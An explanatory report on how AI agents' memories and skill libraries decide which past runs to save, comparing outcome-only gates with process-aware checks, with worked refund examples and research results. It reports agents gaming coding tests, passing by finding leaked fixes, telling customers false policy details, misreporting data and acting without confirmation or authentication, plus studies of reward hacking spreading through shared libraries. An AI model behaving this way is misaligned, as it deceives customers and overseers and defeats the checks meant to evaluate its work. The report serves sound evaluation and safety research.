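# Process-aware admission criteria for agent memory and skill libraries

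## What decides whether an agent's experience is saved for reuse?

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database or a web browser, and using what comes back to choose the next call. Many agents now keep records of past tasks for later agents to use. Most systems decide which records to keep by whether the task succeeded, so later agents can end up copying a success that came from luck or from breaking a rule. Process-aware admission criteria are tests a record must pass before it is saved, and they check how the agent reached its result as well as whether the result was right.

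### How an agent with fixed weights learns

A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and its context, the text it receives for the task at hand. People who run agents usually leave the weights unchanged, but they can put any text into the context. Suppose an agent learns on Monday that a shop's website hides the order number behind a second menu. If the system stores that fact and adds it to the context on Tuesday, the agent can go straight to the second menu without any change to its weights. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a form of "gradient-free learning". Gradients are the quantities that ordinary training uses to adjust weights.

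An agent attempts a task and leaves a trajectory, an ordered record of its observations, reasoning (where the system logs it), tool calls, messages and result. The system then saves the trajectory, or something distilled from it, where later runs can retrieve it. This step is called a memory write. When a new task q arrives, the system looks for similar stored tasks. A common method turns each task description into a list of numbers φ(q) and picks the stored task qᵢ with the highest cosine similarity, φ(q)·φ(qᵢ) / (‖φ(q)‖‖φ(qᵢ)‖). The system adds the matching entries to the agent's context, and the agent starts work.

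Agents rely heavily on the records they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, which performed different tasks: answering questions about hospital records, planning a car's path and detecting network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was right. The hospital agent reached 16.9% accuracy with a fixed memory of 100 correct examples. Adding every run to that memory lowered accuracy to 13.0%, while adding only the runs that matched the known right answer raised it to 38.9%, with fewer than half as many records as adding every run.

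### Trajectories, insights and skills

A store can hold the same experience in several forms. The simplest is the raw trajectory, kept word for word. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared raw trajectories with short scripts that a model summarised from them, on simulated household chores. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the test tasks was 42% without memory, 56% with scripts, 74% with raw trajectories and 78% with both. However, raw trajectories are long, and much of their detail applies to only one task.

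An insight is a written lesson distilled from a trajectory, usually a sentence or two on what to do and when. It takes up little context but is easy to get wrong. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trajectory normally has a single label, success or failure, which does not show which of the many actions caused the outcome, so the model writing the lesson has to guess. In one case, a stored rule said that a task involving a lamp was complete once the object was beside the lit lamp. The trajectory behind the rule contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory. Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory, and had a language model sort them by cause. The model traced 52% of them to a memory item that the agent had followed.

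A skill is a reusable procedure, written as code or instructions, that an agent can retrieve and follow, and a skill library is a store of them. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers and found the word "skill" used for six structurally different things, from Python functions to folders of instructions built around a file named SKILL.md. The important difference for admission is how much an agent can reconsider a saved item before acting on it. An agent may read an insight and decide that it does not apply, but a code skill runs as written, so if the original run left out a step, every later call will too.

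### The admission gate

An admission gate is the rule or evaluator that determines whether an agent's experience is stored after a task. It can be written as a function g that takes a task q and its trajectory τ and returns accept or reject. Xiong and colleagues write it as π(q, e), where e is the agent's execution of the task, with 1 for "store" and 0 for "discard". The memory never grows if the gate always returns 0 and keeps everything if it always returns 1. Useful gates accept some entries and reject others, so they can make two kinds of error, which are false admission (accepting an entry that should stay out) and false rejection (turning away an entry that belongs in the store).

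An outcome-only gate's decision depends only on whether the task succeeded. For a task q and a trajectory τ with outcome o(τ), the gate has the form g(q, τ) = f(q, o(τ)). Two attempts at the same task with the same outcome therefore always get the same verdict, however different their steps and however capable the evaluator. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, confirmed this on a simulated customer-support desk, where the only outcome available to the judge was the agent's final reply. Mohammadi inserted procedural faults into correct runs without changing the reply, then gave a language model the customer's request and the reply. On all 151 pairs, the model gave the faulty run and its clean original the same verdict, stated confidence and written reasons.

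A strict gate can still be based only on the outcome. The strictest one that Xiong and colleagues tested stood in for a human reviewer, but it only compared the agent's output with the known right answer.

Whether an experience is saved can also depend on how success is judged. Benchmarks have an answer key, but a business running a live service has none and commonly asks a language model to read the conversation and decide. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations both ways. The model judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. Two systems that select experiences by outcome alone can therefore save quite different memories from the same runs if one uses an answer key and the other a model judge.

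### Two early designs: Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent built to play the video game Minecraft, set the pattern for skill libraries. One GPT-4 call proposed a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and another wrote a program to do it. The system ran the program, returned any error messages and game feedback to GPT-4, and let it revise the program for up to four rounds. A separate GPT-4 call then used the task and the agent's current state to assess whether the program had achieved the task. If the program passed this check, the system added it to the library under a description of what it did. For later tasks, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs.

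The library helped more than one agent. AutoGPT, a different agent program, succeeded in four of twelve attempts at unfamiliar tasks with the library and in none without it. Judging by the end state was reasonable in Minecraft, where a shovel works the same however the agent got it, and the agent never needs a customer's agreement before acting.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to websites. Its agent saves workflows, each of which describes a goal and the steps that reach it, with particulars such as "dry cat food" replaced by a placeholder for any product name. In the version that learns while doing tasks, a language model judges whether each attempt solved the task, and only attempts judged successful are turned into one or more workflows and added to memory. With GPT-4, the method solved 35.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks,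 compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that used no human-written workflows for those sites. The agent also built new workflows from old ones. After learning to find a place by its name on a map site, it used those steps as the start of a workflow for finding the place's zip code. A flaw in an early workflow could therefore spread to later ones built on it.

### Gates that look at the process

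A process-aware gate also looks at how the agent reached the result. There are four main proposals:

- A step-level check tests each action or message in a trajectory against a stated rule, for example that no refund may precede an eligibility check.
- A trajectory audit hands the whole trajectory, or a lesson drawn from it, to a monitor other than the acting agent; the judge in Song and colleagues' system, for instance, clears a run only if the task succeeded and the reasoning was correct.
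- A contrastive insight is a written lesson that comes from comparing failed and successful attempts, so the evidence for a memory write is a group of trajectories instead of one.
- Human review puts a person between a proposed skill and the library.

A correct result can hide two faults, and these proposals do not all address the same one. One fault is corrupt success, in which the agent completes a task but breaks a rule or misinforms the user along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) named the problem and found it in 27–78% of the successes it examined. Its definition multiplies the benchmark's verdict, 1 or 0, by six further scores of 1 or 0, so a single violation makes the product zero. Four of the six scores cover whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether its statements about the policy were true, whether it did what it claimed to have done,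 and whether the data it reported matched the data it had retrieved. The other two cover the customer's stated wishes and unanswered questions, so the paper's count includes somewhat more than rule-breaking and misinformation.

An unsound success is a correct result that the agent reached through faulty reasoning or chance, possibly without breaking any rules. Song and colleagues found web tasks where the agent answered "none" after an incomplete search or a crash, and "none" happened to be correct. In programming, *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs as "Lucky Passes", with blind retries, missing tests or work done in a muddled order. This is weaker evidence of unsound success because the score measures how orderly the route was, and an agent can take an untidy route to a fix it understands.

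The two faults require different evidence. To find a corrupt success, an evaluator needs the rules and a record of what the agent did and told the user. An unsound success may break no rules, and its only fault may be in the reasoning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their own behaviour-based audit cannot detect correct outputs that rest on flawed inference. They suggest logging the agent's reasoning, although this would slow runs and add more text to process.

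### Four refunds

Suppose a shop's service agent has a written procedure for refunds: authenticate the customer, check that the order is eligible, get the customer's confirmation, then issue the refund. The payment tool does not enforce this procedure and pays out whenever the agent calls it. A customer wants to return an item that cost $100, plus $10 for shipping. The shop keeps a 10% restocking fee and does not refund shipping, so the correct refund is $90. The agent handles this request in four separate runs.

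| Trajectory | What the agent does | Refund | Kind of result | Outcome-only gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows all four steps and calculates correctly | $90 | Sound success | Accepts |
| B | Calculates correctly but never asks for confirmation | $90 | Corrupt success | Accepts |
| C | Follows all four steps, but deducts a 20% fee and adds back the shipping: 100 − 20 + 10 | $90 | Unsound success | Accepts |
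| D | Follows all four steps but forgets the fee | $100 | Failure | Rejects |

In C, the customer sees and confirms only the total, so the agent has said nothing false and has not violated the procedure. The two mistakes appear only in its logged reasoning. Without that log, there would be no way to tell C from A in the record.

A, B and C leave the database in the same correct state, so a gate that depends only on the final state has to accept all three. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, compares the final database with the one correct version and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) noted in *τ-bench* that an agent could earn full marks after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which is almost exactly what happens in trajectory B. They accepted this limitation because the comparison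 was fast and objective, and the benchmark was already hard for the models of the time.

Some outcome-only gates can detect more than the table suggests. The evaluator in Agent Workflow Memory is asked only whether a run solved the task, but it sees the steps as well as the result, so it may also reject a run for a bad process. When Mohammadi showed a judge every step but told it to assess only the reply, it flagged runs with procedural faults 69 percentage points more often than the clean originals. When the same model was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. An evaluator like the one in Agent Workflow Memory might therefore reject B only some of the time.

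Rejecting D also discards useful information. Comparing D with A shows that the fee has to be deducted, but a memory built only from successes never records that comparison. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) makes this criticism of Agent Workflow Memory, which has no way to learn from failures.

Suppose the next customer returns a $200 item, again with $10 shipping. The correct refund is $180. An agent that copies B refunds $180 without asking the customer to confirm. The database is correct again, so the gate accepts this run too, and the store now holds a second example of skipping confirmation. An agent that copies C's arithmetic subtracts $40, adds back $10, and refunds $170.

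## What gets saved when only the result is checked?

The harm done by an outcome-only gate depends on how many successful runs contain a fault and how often a later agent repeats a fault it retrieves. If either number were very low, there would be little reason to check the process. Researchers have mostly measured the two separately. The main counts of faulty successes come from benchmark runs and don't track what happens when a later agent reuses those runs. The main study of how agents copy past records sorted those records only by their final output.

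### Corrupt successes in customer service

Cao and colleagues counted corrupt successes with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which they published in March 2026. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Each model tried every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then acted as judge, reading the company's policy and the whole transcript, and had to point to the turn where any violation happened.

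The method separates the policy, the data the tools returned, the agent's actions and the agent's messages. Each of its four integrity tests compares two of these. The examples below all come from airline runs that τ-bench scored as successes.

| Integrity test | What it compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Policy and actions | Mistral changed a passenger's destination airport, which the policy forbids |
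| Policy faithfulness | Policy and messages | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that did not exist |
| Execution consistency | Messages and actions | GPT-5 got the customer's go-ahead for a transfer or cancellation but never carried it out |
| Data faithfulness | Tool data and messages | Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the tool data implied $542 |

These are four of the six scores that multiply τ-bench's verdict to give the gated score:

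U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is the τ-bench result, the next four terms are the integrity tests in the same order as in the table, and the last two cover the customer's wishes and questions.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
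| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

A gate that checks only outcomes would have admitted every run counted in the first column of figures. With Mistral as the retail agent, about three in four of the saved records would have contained a violation. Mistral also had a higher success rate than Kimi on retail tasks but a lower gated score, so a team that chose between them by success rate would have picked the worse source of memories.

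Some of these faults are hard to notice even in a full transcript. In one case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership, but then wrote "Gold member" in the summary it passed to a human colleague. τ-bench gave the run full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. If the run were saved as a precedent, it would give later agents an example of accepting a customer's claim over the company's records.

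Whether a fault like this reaches later agents also depends on what the system stores. False statements about policy or data made up about 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline runs, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. A raw trajectory keeps those statements, while a workflow that records only the actions would drop most of them but could still include a forbidden action or omit a required check.

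For several reasons, 27–78% may not be the rate that a working admission gate would find. The judge saw information about each task's correct answer, which a live service would not have. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and flagged them least often. The authors read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it on 124. They did not do the same for the successes it had cleared, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. A few flagged faults came from the benchmark itself, when the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no turn to act.

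The score also treats all violations equally, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does, and the published rates combine the two. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would suit an admission gate better. For example, a shop might be willing to keep a record of a well-handled refund in which the agent overlooked one minor question.

### Unearned passes in programming and other work

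Customer service agents are given a written policy, but programming benchmarks often rely on an unwritten rule that the agent should work out the solution itself. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, most of which involve programming. They call a pass unearned if the agent got credit without showing the ability that the task was meant to measure. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if there is also evidence that a specific way around the task existed, that the agent intended to use it, and that it bore on the grade.

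An automatic scan first flagged suspicious steps, and then a language model judged every run. A second model challenged the first one's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. To check the verdicts, two authors separately labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. This is a small sample, and it leaves out the eight runs on which the two authors disagreed.

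Violation rates varied widely across models and benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, the rate is the share of tasks in which any passing attempt contained a violation, counting only tasks that all the compared models passed. It rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to none of 96 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13% and Fable 5's was 1%.

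The drop in the newest models may not mean that they behave better. In many of the violations, the model found a finished solution that had been left within reach in the test environment, and the environments were not equally secure. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain only a little of the drop, since Fable 5's rate was 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. The rate of faulty successes depends on the model and on what the environment leaves open, so a builder cannot assume a standard rate.

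Saving these passes to memory could be worse than saving nothing. If an agent passes by finding the official fix, the most reusable lesson in its trajectory is to look for the official fix, and that won't help with a bug nobody has fixed yet.

An unearned pass doesn't always mean the agent cheated. One agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the task required. Luo and colleagues treated this as a weakness in the benchmark's check, and a better check on the result would have caught it.

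Weak outcome checks can also fill a memory with failed runs labelled as successes. ReasoningBank is a memory system in which a language model labels each run a success or a failure. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared those labels with the correct results on WebArena's shopping tasks. Of the entries labelled as successes, 52.9% came from failed runs with a Gemini model and 59.5% with a GPT model. These entries are plain failures rather than corrupt or unsound successes, so a more accurate judge of the result could remove them without looking at the process.

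### Agents copy the records they retrieve

Xiong and colleagues call the copying they found in all three of their agents "experience-following". The hospital agent answers questions by writing code, so they used a program that detects copied code to measure how closely its outputs matched stored ones. The driving agent showed the same pattern when they replaced its underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

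To see how this affects a growing memory, they gave each agent a small starting set of records and then a sequence of tasks, with 2,392 for the hospital agent, 2,000 for the driving agent and 1,200 for the agent that detects network attacks. They compared four admission rules. One added nothing to the starting set, and one added every run. A lenient rule used a language model to judge each run, and a strict rule stood in for a careful human reviewer.

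| Admission rule | Hospital records (accuracy, %) | Driving (success rate, %) | Network attacks (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Lenient selection | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict selection | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

On the driving tasks, lenient selection did worse than saving nothing. The judge checked only whether the planned path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, and a path can pass all three checks and still be far from the correct one. Memory size doesn't explain why strict selection did so much better, because the lenient memory ended up with 1,161 records and the strict one with 1,178.

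The lenient rule worked better on the hospital tasks. It relied only on the agent's own signal that it had finished, yet accuracy nearly doubled compared with the fixed memory. The rule added 1,781 records, but the agent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 tasks correctly (31.35%), so more than half of the added records must have held wrong answers. These records may still have helped because code that gives a wrong answer can show how to search the right part of the database.

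Errors in the driving agent's memory also built up over time. Xiong and colleagues repeated the runs with the same retrieved examples, but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The ordinary runs immediately did worse than the corrected ones. The gap then widened under the add-everything and lenient rules, but slowly closed under strict selection. Xiong and colleagues call this process error propagation, in which the agent copies a flawed record, the system saves the result, and a later run copies that result.

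A poor evaluator can also do damage when its scores determine which records to delete. On the network tasks, deleting records whose later uses had scored badly raised accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% with the strict evaluator, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% with the lenient one.

However, strict selection checked only the result. For the hospital and network agents, the rule checked whether the agent's answer contained the known right answer, and for the driving agent it measured the distance between the planned path and the correct one. A hospital query that reached the right number through faulty code would have entered the strict memory. The experiment supports checking results accurately, but it does not test whether checking the process adds anything.

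It does give some reason to expect faulty steps to spread. The hospital agent's stored output was its code, so the agent was copying a method as well as an answer. An agent that retrieves refund run B from the earlier example might well copy the correct calculation and also skip the confirmation, as run B did.

### Faults in the method

Studies from late 2026 test stored methods more directly. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills with the same purpose, one with a correct rule and the other with a wrong one. An agent then tried 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps. It succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the wrong ones. The wrong skills did little direct damage, since the drop from 23% to 20% is one task. The bigger loss was the help that correct skills would have given.

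Wang and colleagues point out that a bad rule can return after it is deleted, because the runs it shaped stay in memory and a model can derive the same rule from them again. To look for signs of this, they flagged lessons whose retrieval was associated with lower success. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were themselves flagged more often. This is only an association, and difficult tasks could produce it without any inherited error.

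In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot agent learned from unexplained successes. In four of its seven successful training runs at putting a pen in a holder, the success signal arrived during a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The stored lesson was still to make late adjustments, even though it included a note that the cause was uncertain. The agent then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. *Hippo* describes a similar case in which an agent retrieved an unsupported lesson for three related tasks and failed all eight attempts at each.

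It is easier to show that the robot agent copied stored coordinates than that copying them caused harm. Across all tasks, the agent failed 93 of 510 tests, and in 41 of those failures it had reused stored coordinates for at least a quarter of its movements. But when tightening nuts, it relied on stored coordinates in both its 14 successes and its six failures.

### How a shortcut spreads through a library

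In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring faulty successes and their repetition together. They trained two small models until the models often passed coding tests by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problem. They then gave some of these passing solutions to agents without such training, as examples from a team library, and had those agents solve new problems. The library in effect had an outcome-only gate, since a solution needed only to pass. They counted a new solution as cheating if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check.

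When given ten examples from the more influential of the two models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Most of the open-weight models hardly copied the trick. When the examples came from models that had missed part of the training, no agent's rate was much above 2%. The trick's appearance seems to have mattered, because the more influential model's version looked like ordinary supporting code for tests.

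Another experiment used a shared memory, in which a cheating agent and a clean one solved the same tasks and stored their solutions with the test results. The rates were 29% for Opus 4.7, 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% for Opus 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The clean agent's solutions may have diluted the bad examples.

Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare fault will spread through such a system. Suppose that a small fraction x of the passing solutions is faulty, and that each agent sees k of them, chosen at random. The chance that an agent sees exactly one faulty example is about kx, and the chance of seeing more is small enough to ignore. Let θ be the probability that the agent copies the fault after seeing one such example, and u the probability that it solves a task honestly without one. About kθx of the new attempts then pass by cheating and about u pass honestly. The faulty share of the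 next set of passing solutions is therefore roughly

x′ ≈ (kθ / u) × x

The fault dies out if kθ/u is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples (k = 5) and has a 5% chance of copying (θ = 0.05). If agents solve half of their tasks honestly (u = 0.5), the ratio is 0.5 and the faulty share halves with each generation. If they solve only a fifth honestly, the ratio is 1.25 and the share grows by a quarter each generation. An outcome-only gate is therefore riskiest on hard tasks, where there are few honest successes to displace the faulty ones.

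The experiments fit this pattern. Each agent in a chain learned from the previous agent's passing solutions, and only the first agent saw work from the original cheating model. Across all the tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating. On tasks that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and it increased in one set of chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the formula assumes that agents never cheat without a bad example, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that some recent models do.

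In those Gemini chains, the code comments that justified the cheating also became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift at NASA, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in 1986 and the crew of Challenger died.

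A saved shortcut can become accepted in much the same way. An agent skips a step, nothing goes wrong, and the gate stores the run as a success, so the next agent finds an approved example of skipping the step. NASA staff knew about the damage and discussed it, but an outcome-only gate doesn't check whether a step was skipped. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a related drift in a simulated customer-service agent, which, as its memory grew, began to pursue its score in ways that undermined the real goal.

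Hu and colleagues planted the fault deliberately, so their experiment does not show how often ordinary agents would save one to a library. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines the closely related question of whether chance affects an agent's next decision through the lessons a model writes. But no study found so far measures, in one system, both how many faulty successes ordinary agents save and how many of those faults later agents repeat. Multiplying Cao and colleagues' 27% by a copying rate from Hu and colleagues would not provide that measurement, because later agents may copy a false statement to a customer much more or much less readily than a trick in code.

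## What do step-by-step policy checks catch?

A step-level check would reject refund run B because it lacks a confirmation. *PROBE* (2026), which presents a system for auditing agents against company policy, gives a similar case from travel. An agent finds the cheapest flight and books it before the customer has agreed to the itinerary and price, a fault that shows only in the order of events in the log.

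### Turning a policy into tests

The first step is to split the policy into separate rules, each with a condition and a requirement. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, writes a rule as

φ = G ∀x (ρ(x) ⇒ χ(x))

G means "at every point in the run", x is whatever the rule applies to, ρ is the condition and χ is the requirement. In the refund procedure, x could be an order, ρ(x) could be "the agent issues a refund on x" and χ(x) could be "the customer has already confirmed". A run breaks the rule if, at any point, the condition holds and the requirement does not.

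The shop's refund policy could produce these tests:

| Written rule | Test on the log | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer | A successful authentication comes before the refund | Code |
| Check eligibility | An eligibility lookup comes before the refund and returned "eligible" | Code |
| Get confirmation | The customer agreed to the stated amount before the refund | Language model |
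| Keep 10%, don't refund shipping | The refund is 90% of the item's price | Code |

Run B fails the third test and passes the others.

Code can check whether an agent followed a rule if the rule depends only on tool calls and stored data. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow policy, uses coded tests for four kinds of rule: actions that must come before others, lists of allowed values, the required state of the data, and actions forbidden in certain conditions. The benchmark replays each run on a fresh copy of the environment, so every test uses the data as they stood when the agent acted. This matters for refunds, because an order may stop being eligible once the refund has gone through. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) uses a simpler test that checks each call's tool name and parameters against a list and stops at the first violation.

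Checking a rule requires a language model when the rule depends on what somebody meant. If the customer replies "fine, whatever", code can find the message but can't easily determine whether it is a confirmation. A shop could avoid the problem by making customers press a button to confirm, which would leave a record that code can read.

A test of step order also has to check what the earlier step returned. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long handbook, describes an agent that searched for written authorisation from two named people, found none and went ahead anyway. A test that checked only whether the search came first would have passed this run.

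### AgentPex

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model both to find an agent's rules and to check whether the agent followed them. The model reads the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and tool descriptions, then lists rules about replies, the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls and the values each tool accepts. It is instructed to extract only rules that the text states explicitly and to return an empty list if there are none. For an airline agent, it produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps.

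AgentPex also predicts a plan and a final state from the customer's request. Separate evaluators, each a prompt to the same model, then score the run from 0 to 100 against each set of rules or predictions. The plan is only a prediction of how to do the task, so an agent can depart from it without breaking the policy.

In one airline run on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find and cancel duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave the run full marks. AgentPex scored it at 85. It flagged four stylistic faults, including a remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. It also flagged four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, and flagged that the agent didn't look up the reservations again after cancelling them.

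Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all old models by late 2026. Of the 58 Claude runs with full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

The flags seem fairly reliable. Human annotators reviewed 13 of them from the telecom runs and found no false alarms. Of ten extracted rules, nine matched the prompt and one had lost a condition. However, the annotators reviewed only two evaluations that had found no violation, so the number of missed violations is unknown.

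AgentPex can't replace a check on the result. Runs that failed the task tended to get lower scores for their replies, but a cut-off of 65 caught only 48% of the failed runs.

### One formatting rule and the question of severity

In the Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids. All but 12 of the 140 runs had this formal fault, so at least 46 of the 58 successful runs had it. At most two of the 48 flagged successes were flagged only for other faults. The published counts don't show how many of the rest also had a more serious fault, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of how often a successful run would set a harmful example.

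The number of violations is also a poor guide to their seriousness. On rules about the order of steps, o4-mini averaged 80.6 and Claude 59.2. Yet only o4-mini skipped required authentication, changing customers' accounts without it seven times. Claude's extra text probably wouldn't bother a customer, but a stranger could exploit an agent that changes accounts without checking who is asking.

Huang found the same formatting fault in 452 of 456 telecom runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted it separately. The checks didn't need a language model because code could test the 20 audited rules Huang used. Two separately written versions of the checker agreed on every rule in every run, although both relied on the same interpretation of the rules.

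Even with the formatting rule excluded, 160 of the 225 runs that passed the benchmark broke at least one rule. However, four of the rules depend on information about the phone's fault that the agent never saw, and they account for 307 of the 540 remaining violations.

A clearer case is the rule against restoring a phone line once the record shows that its contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. In one of those 30, the agent read that the contract had expired, helped the customer pay an overdue bill, restored the line and transferred the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark required only the transfer, so the run passed. Of the 30 runs that broke the rule, 22 passed, and an outcome-only gate would have saved all 22 as examples to follow.

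### Lower rates in newer tests

Violations are much rarer in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software. Across sixteen model runs, agents broke a prohibition in 232 (8.8%) of the 2,640 trials on tasks with explicit prohibitions, and met every requirement in 1,764. Even if all 232 trials were otherwise successful, only about 12% of successes would be corrupt. The prohibitions cover forbidden actions, forbidden arguments and protected data, so a tactless remark or a badly formatted message would not normally count as a violation.

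A strict gate could save an example of most tasks if each task were attempted many times. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave eight models four attempts each at 648 tasks and used coded rules to find tool calls that exceeded the agent's authorisation. On average, 33.7% of the attempts at a task succeeded without a violation. About 86% of tasks had at least one clean success, and only 35 tasks were completed solely by runs with violations. Few services would make as many as 32 attempts at each task, so a strict gate might still leave them too few runs to save.

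### Rejecting any violation or subtracting points

After the tests run, the gate combines their results into one decision. A categorical gate accepts a run only if the task succeeded and no test failed. It can do this by multiplying the scores, as Cao and colleagues' gated score does. Run B scores 1 for the task outcome but 0 for confirmation, so the product is 0 and the gate rejects it.

A weighted gate adds up points for good work and subtracts penalties. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphForge*, use one to select runs for training a model on office tasks. A language model judges the files the agent produced, and the score is

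Q = (Σ wₖaₖ − Σ λⱼvⱼ) / Σ wₖ

Each wₖ is the weight of a requirement, aₖ is the fraction of it that the agent met, and λⱼ is the penalty for prohibited outcome j. At admission, vⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if not. The gate requires Q above 0.90, and 59.2% of tasks produced a run that passed. GraphForge selects training data, and its penalties apply to the finished work, but the same formula could score steps before a memory write.

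Suppose the shop gives 5 points for the correct refund, 2 for authentication, 2 for the eligibility check and 1 for a closing message with a reference number. Run B earns all 10. Whether it passes depends on the penalty for the missing confirmation and on how much other work the run contains.

| Run | Score | Weighted gate | Categorical gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, penalty of 0.8 | (10 − 0.8) / 10 = 0.92 | Accepts | Rejects |
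| B, penalty of 3 | (10 − 3) / 10 = 0.70 | Rejects | Rejects |
| B within a longer job worth 40 points, penalty of 3 | (40 − 3) / 40 = 0.925 | Accepts | Rejects |
| A without the closing message | 9 / 10 = 0.90 | Rejects | Accepts |

The third row shows the main problem with a weighted gate. The agent still refunds money without asking, but the other work in a longer job offsets the penalty. If the rest of the run is perfect, the gate accepts a violation whenever its penalty is less than a tenth of the total weight. To make a rule absolute, the shop would have to raise its penalty in proportion to the size of the job.

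The judge can also miss small faults. When Su and colleagues deleted a worksheet that a requirement relied on, the score for that requirement fell by 0.377. Corrupting individual rows, numbers or citations lowered it by less than 0.03.

AgentPex combines its scores in a third way, taking a weighted average of the evaluators' scores but capping the total at the lowest score from any critical evaluator. High scores elsewhere therefore can't make up for a very low critical score. Its instructions list confirmation among the critical rules about replies, but they class a procedural fault in that group as only moderate if the final state is correct. Run B's missing confirmation would therefore count for less because the refund happened to be right.

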